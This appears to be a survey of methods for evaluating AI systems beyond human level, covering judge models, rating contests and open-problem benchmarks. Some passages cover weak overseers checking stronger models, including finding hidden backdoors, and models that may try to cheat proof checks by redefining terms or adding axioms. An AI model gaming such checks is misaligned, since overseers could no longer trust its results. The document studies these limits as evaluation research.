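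Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between overseer and system directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. Language models of different strengths played four games in which a weaker model tried to keep a stronger one in check. The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should score about 10 points out of 11. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger:

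| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the gap was larger. The exact percentages depend on the rules of each game, which can make a backdoor easier or harder to hide. The large differences between games are more informative, because they show that no single number describes how far above its own level a judge can evaluate work. A tester would have to measure that distance separately for each kind of work.

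### Judge models

Testers usually use a single judge model, an AI model that grades other models' output. The judge receives a piece of work with instructions, and perhaps some background, and either scores it or chooses the better of two responses. Choosing between pairs takes more effort as the number of models grows, since comparing 20 models with each other means 190 pairs. Scoring avoids this, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that scores may miss small differences and may shift when testers change the judge.

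According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), judge models became popular because they agreed well enough with people on many open-ended tasks and cost far less. Developers now also use them to choose training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect the next model's behavior as well as its scores.

Judge models tend to rate their own output, longer responses and responses with lists more highly, and their verdict can depend on which response comes first. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such biases reward confident fabrication that fits the judge's existing beliefs. *EuroExec* reports that one leading model, when tried as a judge, immediately showed the biases that others had reported. Testers can correct for length or swap the order of responses, but they can't correct for biases they don't know about.

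A judge can be fairly accurate and still rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and every model it grades also gets those 80 right. A model with 85 correct answers shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so the judge marks 95 of its answers correct. A model with 95 correct answers shares only 5 of those mistakes and scores 85, while a perfect model scores 80. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when the graded models are right wherever the judge is right. The effect is less extreme with real models, but when Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models on MMLU, its ranking differed greatly from the true one, even though it scored 79% itself.

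### How many human labels can a judge save?

Testers can correct a judge's bias without knowing its cause, by having people grade a small random sample of the same work. Suppose a judge approves 80% of a model's answers. On the sample, people approve 90% and the judge again approves 80%. The tester adds the ten-point difference to the judge's overall figure and estimates that 90% of the answers are right. In symbols,

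estimate = (judge's average on many answers) + (average of human score − judge's score on the sample)

The correction removes the bias on average, but it is only as precise as the sample allows. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels this method, or any other unbiased one, could save. Let s be 1 if an answer is truly correct and 0 if not, let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same scale, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge,

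saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. The saving factor is then at most 2, so a tester who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

A concrete case shows why. Suppose a model gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdict is also right 900 times out of 1,000. The best such judge catches all 100 of the model's mistakes. Its own 100 errors must then all be good answers that it rejected, so it has rejected 200 answers and only half of them are really wrong. The tester needs people to find out how many of the rejections are justified, and that still takes more than half as many labels as grading the model without a judge. The formula gives these numbers for four different judges of the same model:

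| Verdicts that are right | Mistakes caught, out of 100 | Good answers rejected, out of 900 | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 556 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 802 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 101 |

The judge in the third row is right as often as the judges above it, but it approves everything, so its verdicts don't help distinguish good work from bad. High agreement with human graders is therefore poor evidence that a judge model is useful, especially when most of the work is good. Dorner and colleagues show that a tester who knows only that a judge agrees with people 85% of the time can trust its ranking of two models only when their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

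The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the tester picks the human-graded sample at random, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, since otherwise a judge could easily be more accurate than the model it grades. For the correction method above, the limit still holds if the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no. It also holds if a crowd of non-experts replaces the judge model, because the theorem doesn't depend on the kind of judge.

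Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on MMLU and on a chatbot benchmark. With yes/no verdicts, the saving factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Other groups' experiments rarely found increases in effective sample size of more than 50%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most testers either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times. It proposes building the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate. The theorem covers testers who have to learn those rates from the sample, so testers who reliably know them from another source could save more labels than it allows. But rates measured on older models may not hold for a new model whose mistakes are subtler.

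### Models that share mistakes

A judge is less likely to catch a model's mistakes if it makes the same mistakes itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

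Goel, Struber and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Their measure of similarity allowed for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of asking several judges. If three judges each miss 10% of a model's mistakes independently, only 0.1% will get past all three. If they always miss the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge. Using judges from different companies is still sensible, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they are less independent than they appear. Human graders' mistakes probably overlap less with a model's.

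### Judging research proposals

Anthropic would like AI to take over some safety research, which requires telling good research ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability by asking models which of two proposals experienced researchers preferred.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals answering 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Keeping only the revised scores in which a researcher had strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. For the final 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues also required a gap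 of at least two points between the scores. Other researchers' scores then agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. It matched only 48% when it used little computing, so thinking longer seemed to help, but the other models did not improve consistently with more computing. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The test can show that the models fell short of the researchers, but it can't reliably rank the models.

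Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, and its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A better prompt might therefore close part of the gap without any improvement in the model's judgement.

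A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong, a discussion site, that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model reasoned only briefly and had no web search. The objection applies to the human labels as much as to the model's score, because hasty preferences are a poor standard to score a model against.

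Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Given the margin of error, only a score below about 40% would be good evidence that a model systematically preferred the proposals the researchers liked less. The rerun suggests that large gains in mathematics and programming have not brought similar gains on this test.

Even a model with perfect judgement would not score 100% on TASTE. If the researchers who set the labels and those who checked them were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, an agreement rate of 77% would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then also score about 87%, because it would lose marks whenever the label was wrong. TASTE can therefore detect models that are worse than the researchers, as today's seem to be, but it couldn't show how much better than the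 researchers a superhuman judge was.

A larger test would reduce the uncertainty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. With that many independent right-or-wrong judgements, the margin of error would be about three percentage points instead of ten, though the labels would still reflect what reviewers believed.

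Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests. As with TASTE, the only answer key is informed opinion. If models start to disagree with people more often on such a task, testers will need other evidence to tell whether the models have become better or worse judges.

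### Where judging is easier than doing

A judge can exceed the label-saving limit on tasks where checking the work takes less skill than producing it, and programming offers some of the best opportunities for this. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 20.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated flawless. It sometimes reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer false problems than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

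This kind of help depends on a criticism being easier to check than the work. Someone can run a program to see whether a reported bug is real, and a debater can quote the line that settles a question about a story. But if a critic objects that a research proposal will probably lead nowhere, the judge has to make the same difficult forecast as the proposer. *TastyBench* tried to use a later outcome instead of opinion, asking models which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the test's makers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of whether research was worth doing.

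## Can AI systems test and rank one another?

A game between two chess programs has a clear result even if no spectator understands the moves. Manheim points out that such games showed differences in strength that grandmasters' assessments could not. For about ten years after Deep Blue, the best programs were not much stronger than the best people, and they pulled far ahead only later. A grandmaster who lost to a slightly stronger program and to a vastly stronger one might not have noticed which was better.

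A contest between AI systems gets harder as the competitors improve, which makes it attractive for measuring abilities beyond human level. But most work, unlike a game, has no rules that determine who did better.

### How Elo ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use. Each player has a rating R, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score of player A against player B is

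E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A is 200 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A should score about 76 points in 100 games.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

After each game, organisers raise the rating of a player who scored more than E and lower the rating of one who scored less. Rankings of language models often use the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the results at once instead of updating game by game:

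P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the two players' abilities, and multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *MathDuels* that the formula is the same as the Rasch model for exams, with an opponent in place of an item. Adding a strong player to a tournament is therefore like adding a hard item to an exam.

Ratings can also compare players too unequal to have a close game. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, the formula puts A 400 points above C and predicts that A would score 91% against C. A chain of programs, each somewhat better than the one before, can therefore extend the scale far beyond the best human player.

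### What a rating leaves out

Only differences between ratings affect the formula, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change nothing. To learn how good the players are in absolute terms, organisers need to include some whose strength they already know. OpenAI's o3 won a chess contest for language models in August 2025, but the news site Chessdom put its estimated human rating at 1686, about the level of an ordinary club player. The runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, was at 1395. Nobody could have told from the 291-point gap alone whether the two were beginners or grandmasters.

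A rating also hides cycles. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. All three get the same rating, so the formula wrongly predicts that every pair is evenly matched. If the organisers enter a second copy of B, A's rating rises and C's falls, although neither has changed.

The rating scale becomes compressed near perfect play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a program that loses one game in 50 to a perfect opponent and draws the rest scores 0.49, which puts it 7 rating points behind. A program that loses one game in 500 is 0.7 points behind. Making a tenth as many decisive mistakes therefore gains a program about 6 points, as much as a weak player would gain from a tiny improvement. Two systems with almost equal ratings may be close in ability, or they may differ in ways that the game's results can no longer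 show.

Finally, a rating measures skill only in the game that produced it, so a language model's rating in one game may be weak evidence of how useful the model is at work.

### Contests between language models

The 2025 chess event took place on Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind runs with the data science site Kaggle. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the final ranking comes from every model playing every other many times, because a knockout tournament depends too much on luck. The platform has since added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players argue over which of them are secretly werewolves. Oran Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and the Werewolf rankings in February 2026. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which can't easily influence who wins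 a game of chess but has more influence over which games count.

A more recent contest shows why it helps to measure models' absolute level as well as their rank. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Each model did this five times, and the resulting programs played 13 fixed opponents, ten of them competitive programs written by people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came clearly first, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written programs, a gap of roughly 450 Elo points. Games among the models alone would have shown Astra's lead but not this gap.

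An earlier version of the contest used Elo ratings. McPheeters replaced them with win rates against the fixed opponents so that scores from different generations of models would be comparable. But a fixed set of opponents has a ceiling, just as a fixed set of questions does.

The StarCraft ranking had little in common with Artificial Analysis's overall index of general ability. The rank correlation between them was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated, though nine models are too few for a precise figure. The correlation was higher with a test of olympiad programming and with a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that developers may have tuned their models for the best-known benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that writing a StarCraft program in an hour takes fairly specialized skills.

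Using several games reduces dependence on any one of them. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) combines results from ten games in a single Bradley–Terry ranking, weighted so that games with many matches don't dominate it. A scheduler assigns most matches to pairs of systems whose order is still uncertain, which reduced the number of matches by 62%. The method also lists the skills each game requires. This shows what the collection covers, but not which skills are missing from the list.

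When no rules decide the winner, someone has to judge. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a rating of 1527 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 22nd with 1488. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's only 56% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, which solved two open problems about black holes, had 1503 points, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Voters may be asking questions that both models answer well, or they may be unable to tell which answer is better. Either way, the grandmasters' problem recurs, because the ratings can reflect only differences that voters notice.

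### Turning mathematics into a contest

Mathematicians once tested one another in problem-solving duels. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia of Venice to a contest in which each man left thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to solve the other's. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Xu, Jin and colleagues tell this story to show that experts can measure each other when nobody else could write a hard enough exam.

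A duel needs protection against a player who sets impossible or meaningless problems, and it needs someone to decide disputed answers. Marro and colleagues tried to provide both in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, their protocol for questions beyond people's understanding.

People supply only a topic, such as algebraic geometry, and a model writes a question on it and a full answer. Every other model then looks for faults in both. A critic can claim that the answer contains a particular error, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer skips too many steps for anyone to check it. One successful claim removes the question, so a model can't win with a question it can't answer itself unless every other model misses the error in its answer.

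If the question survives, the other models answer it. The model that wrote the question then accepts or challenges each answer. A challenge must cite specific evidence of an error, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. The two models debate the claimed error for up to five turns each. The remaining models judge the claim, and their verdict stands if it is unanimous. Otherwise, a person reads the claim and the debate and rules on that claim alone.

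In one case from the trial, a model answering a question about operators, a kind of mathematical function, confused two ways of measuring their size. The question's author pointed to the mistaken sentence, and the answering model conceded the error. Five of the six judge models upheld the claim. The sixth, the old model GPT-3.5, wrote that the claim was valid but voted against it, so the case went to a person.

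The answering model wins if the author accepts its answer or the attack fails. The author wins if the answering model gives no answer or the attack succeeds. Marro and colleagues call a surviving answer "critique-resilient" rather than correct, since stronger critics might still find an error in it.

### Two ratings for each model

The protocol fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model to these wins and losses. The probability that an answer survives is

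P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the answering model's skill, α is the author's skill at setting questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If a model with β = 3 answers a question with δ = 0.5 from an author with α = 1, then β − α − δ = 1.5 and the answer has an 82% chance of surviving. If the author's α were 2.5, the difference would be 0 and the chance 50%. Nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard, because their difficulty is estimated by fitting the formula to the results.

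The number α combines two abilities, writing hard questions and finding mistakes in the answers. Marro and colleagues tried to separate these but couldn't do so from the results, because an answer that survives is recorded as the same win whether the question was easy or its author missed an error. They advise against reading α as a measure of general ability, since a high β is better evidence of that.

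### What the trial found

The trial used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which made 352 questions, and the other seven models supplied 2,464 answers. The critics passed 271 of the questions. All 44 questions from each of the four strongest models passed, but only 8 of GPT-3.5's did, even with up to five attempts per topic. The 271 questions produced 1,897 results, of which the answering models won 1,226 and the models that wrote the questions won 671. The experiments cost about $3,300 in model fees and took about 90 hours of work by people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science.

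The resulting ranking of answering skill resembled the models' ranking on three recent mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Ratings fitted to some of the questions also predicted which model would win on the rest with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. Marro and colleagues then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.976, and it didn't change at all when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator.

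These results show that the protocol produces stable, sensible rankings without an answer key. They are much weaker evidence that it would work on questions beyond human understanding.

### Did the trial go beyond its human checkers?

The published sample questions are like those in graduate textbooks. One is to find the genus (roughly, the number of holes) of a curve with a given equation, and another is to find the entropy of a standard example from chaos theory. Many mathematicians could answer them, and the adjudicators were allowed to use language models and to skip questions outside their competence. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study superhuman evaluation directly, so they used weak models as stand-ins for future people, to test whether a model that couldn't answer the questions could still judge claims about the answers. One of these models, GPT-3.5, got only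 16% of its answers right, as estimated using a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

The agreement between weak and human adjudicators is less impressive than it sounds, because the human adjudicators ruled on only 61 claims in the main run, 44 of them about the rated answers. Replacing those rulings could directly change only about 2% of the 1,897 results, too few to reorder eight very unequal models.

Most claims were also valid. The judge models unanimously upheld 566 claims about answers and unanimously rejected 10, so an adjudicator who approved every claim would nearly always have been right. GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's 95% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2's did. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be the better judge of mathematics, so the test was probably too easy to separate them. A harder test would give the judges as many false claims as true ones, including some false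 ones that a strong model had made as convincing as possible.

### How much the weak models helped

Including much weaker models also made the correlations with the competitions look better. On all three competitions, four of the models scored between 1% and 28%, and the other four between 82% and 98%. Any reasonable test would put the strong four above the weak four. Suppose a test did that and ordered the models at random within each group. For eight models, the rank correlation is

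ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / 504

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Random order within a group of four gives an average Σd² of 10, so two groups give 20, and ρ is 0.76. The protocol's 0.82 to 0.85 is only a little higher. If it separated the two groups perfectly, the average correlation within each group was only about 0.2 to 0.4.

The protocol may still have ranked the strong models well. On AIME 2025, one of the competitions, three of them scored between 94.9% and 95.8%, with margins of error of about four points, so their scores don't show which was best. The protocol is meant to tell the leading models apart after ordinary exams have saturated, and this comparison can't test whether it does. Such a test would need strong models whose order was known from some other source.

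### When every critic misses the same error

In the main stage of the protocol, each answer has only one critic, the model that wrote the question. These critics accepted 1,201 answers without a dispute, and some of these critics were much weaker than the models whose answers they checked.

To estimate how many wrong answers went undetected, Marro and colleagues looked for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs and judged that 160, or 4.2%, contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors will go undetected as models improve. But leading models often make the same mistakes, and answers that share a mistake don't contradict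 each other, so the true error rate could be well above 0.4%.

Shared errors can also lower the best model's score. Suppose seven models make the same error on 5% of the questions, and an eighth answers those questions correctly. The seven accept one another's wrong answers. When the eighth gives the correct answer, the author disputes it, and the six judges make the same error as the author. The eighth model can defend its answer in the debate, and a short, clear proof might change the verdict. If the judges can't follow its argument, they will vote against it unanimously, so the case will never reach a person. An otherwise perfect model would then win all its games if it shared the error but only 95% if it didn't, just as a faulty answer key can favour a system that copies its mistakes.

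People could catch some of these cases by reviewing a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones. Marro and colleagues note that stronger critics can re-examine the old questions later, and the ratings can then be recalculated. Neither remedy would catch an error that both people and the best available models miss.

### Leaving people out

*MathDuels* runs a similar contest with almost no human involvement. Nineteen models each wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems, making 10,062 attempts in all. To make the problems hard, each model first wrote instructions for itself, wrote a problem, and then revised it to require deeper reasoning. In a test with four strong models as authors, these extra steps raised the solvers' error rate from 5% to 25%. Even so, 39% of the problems in the main contest did not separate the models, because every solver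 got them right.

GPT-5.4 had the highest rating for solving problems, at 2268 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2214, but Gemini led in setting them, at 1624 to 1473. The overall score weights the two skills equally, which puts Gemini first. GPT-5.4 would rank first if solving counted for more than about 74% of the score.

Xu, Jin and colleagues also looked at what happened when the two strongest models joined. Of the newcomers' problems, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three previous leaders, compared with 8.0% of the problems from all the other models. The exam therefore became harder without anyone revising it.

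*MathDuels* uses a program to compare final answers and a model, rather than people, to check the problem when a solver disagrees with the author. The model was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the contestants. When the researchers repeated the check with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 414 problems, the two models agreed 97.5% of the time on which problems to exclude and, for the remaining problems, 99.4% of the time on the right answer. They chose different answers on two problems, and each was wrong on one of them. This agreement is reassuring about favouritism, but it can't reveal errors that the two models share. The check also never takes place if every solver agrees with the author's wrong answer.

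*Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) rates models only on the questions they write. The tested model sees how two other models respond to four rounds of questions, then has to write a mathematics question that exactly one of them will get right. Requiring both to fail would be too easy, because anyone can write an impossible question. To write one whose difficulty falls between the two models' abilities, the tested model needs a good idea of how hard the question is, which Pratt and colleagues think requires understanding how to solve it. The two solvers can be weaker than the tested model, so in principle people could test a model more capable than anything available to grade it.

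The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of its attempts, and stronger models generally did better. But the score doesn't depend on which solver was right, so an author can succeed by luck. If two solvers each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, exactly one will be right half the time. An author could therefore beat 44.9% with hard yes/no questions on which both solvers guess, without distinguishing the stronger solver from the weaker one. The test would also saturate once authors could write questions that separate every pair of existing solvers. Pratt and colleagues plan to add stronger solvers as they appear, so the test's difficulty would still depend on the best models available to answer the questions.

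### An exam that people cannot pass

*Measuring ASI*, an essay on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, proposes having an AI write an exam that nobody could pass, even experts with search engines, software and other AI models. The AI would have to have the answers, and people would have to be able to verify them easily once they saw them. A proof of an unproven mathematical conjecture would qualify as an answer. The essay argues that an AI that can produce such an exam is obviously far more intelligent than people.

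An AI could satisfy the original conditions with Cook's trick of multiplying two huge primes and asking for the factors. A condition added to the essay in February 2026 closed this loophole by requiring the AI to solve its own exam without the answer key.

Two models tried the exam under the original conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to guess a 20-word sentence it had written, given the first letter of each word and two numerical totals. Many other sentences might fit the same clues, and knowing which one the model had written would not show intelligence. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words and asked for the rule behind them, but the rule it then gave in its answer key failed on the first word. Both models wrote that they did not meet the standard.

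Unlike the contests, this exam doesn't rank AIs, because each one either writes a convincing exam or doesn't. An AI with great ability in medicine or strategy might still fail because people couldn't verify its answers. It would also be hard to establish that nobody can pass the AI's exam. For example, some Erdős problems listed as open turned out to have published answers.

A reader of the essay suggested requiring that a different AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, also be able to solve the exam. This would rule out riddles about what the setter has in mind, much as the first stage of Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is meant to rule out meaningless questions. But if only a different AI counted, the rule would also exclude any question that just one system could answer.

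## Can unsolved problems and real outcomes replace the answer key?

A test maker who can recognise a correct answer can set a question without knowing the answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends such questions as one replacement for classic reasoning benchmarks, which Epoch AI called obsolete in May 2026. Epoch AI advised test makers to give up at least one of four features of these benchmarks: the tasks are text-only, human experts can do them within several hours, they are easy to grade, and human experts do them better than AI.

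Some tests that go beyond plain text are still easy for people. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked which step each part first appears in. The leading models scored around 40%. Test makers who give up easy grading can use judges from an existing institution. In 2025 the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. To aim directly above human level, test makers have to stop requiring that experts outperform AI and set tasks that nobody has managed to do.

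### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI followed its own advice and collected unsolved mathematical problems. According to *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians decides which are interesting enough. Someone must have posed each problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The board sorts the problems into four tiers. The top tier, "breakthrough", is for results that the typical mathematician would want to know about even outside their own area.

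Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, so nobody could try them all. To check a proposed grid, the program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to a problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* and credited three people and Claude. According to the benchmark's change log, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. A day earlier it had marked another problem as solved by humans, although the team that solved it had also used AI and one member thought it practically impossible to separate the two contributions. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental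 but did not work autonomously, and moved several problems to it. A program can check whether a solution is correct, but it can't determine how much of the solution came from the AI, which is what a benchmark is supposed to measure.

Epoch AI also removed two problems because their checking programs would not reliably recognise correct solutions. It removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the program to check.

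Judging a problem's importance in advance was also difficult. The first problem AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian expected the solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

After an expansion in July 2026, the collection had 50 problems. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of them have no solution its programs could accept, because the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. That would be 5 to 20 problems, so a system that solved 30 might have solved every solvable problem or only two thirds of them. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it and doesn't give models percentage scores.

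### What a proof checker guarantees

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, so there is no grid or number for a program to check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, solves this by requiring proofs in Lean, which a program can check. Its 68 conjectures come from Bloom's database of Erdős problems, and all were open in August 2026. A model may either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. The exception would be a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's basic axioms.

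Lean's kernel is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Since models may try to cheat, Adamczewski and Bloom run every submission through a stricter checker called Comparator. It confirms that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the official ones, so a model can't make a conjecture trivial by changing what "prime" means. Comparator also rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, so a model can't assume the result. Finally, it runs the whole proof through the kernel again in an environment the model can't access.

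If the kernel, Comparator and its protective software work properly, an accepted submission proves the official statement. People still have to make sure that this statement says what they meant. One of the 68 conjectures, due to Erdős and Ernst Straus, is that for every whole number n above 2 there are positive whole numbers x < y < z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

Suppose someone writing the Erdős–Straus conjecture in Lean forgets to require that the denominators be positive. The problem then becomes easy, because 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/30 and a similar formula works for every odd n, while even n are easy even with the requirement. Lean would accept a proof of the faulty version, but the real conjecture would still be open.

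Mistakes of this kind are common when nobody checks the statements. On the website Left to Solve, volunteers use their AI agents to work on open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that the site listed 2,616 problems as solved within days of its launch in November 2026. The site's activity page included valid proofs of misstated questions.

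Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page proof of a major result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library. A month later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers within a day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. People could therefore be sure the proof was correct long before they understood it.

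Requiring Lean can make a model look weaker than it is. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money or time while translating it, especially if the argument relies on known results that are not yet in Lean's library. Epoch AI chose not to use Lean for its 50 open problems partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from translation.

### From a list of successes to a success rate

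AI companies already test their models on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company does this during development. In May 2026, one such test produced a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946.

The October release was much larger, with 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of those it was given. The company has not published the list of failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model, or give another model the same test.

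*FrontierMath Erdős* was a response to this lack of controlled evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that people announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely make clear how much human guidance a model had. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Scientific American had reported that, in an earlier wave, most of the AI help with Erdős problems was a kind of literature search. Bloom therefore chose problems that had remained unsolved despite serious attention and whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal.

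Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is modest for an important open problem.

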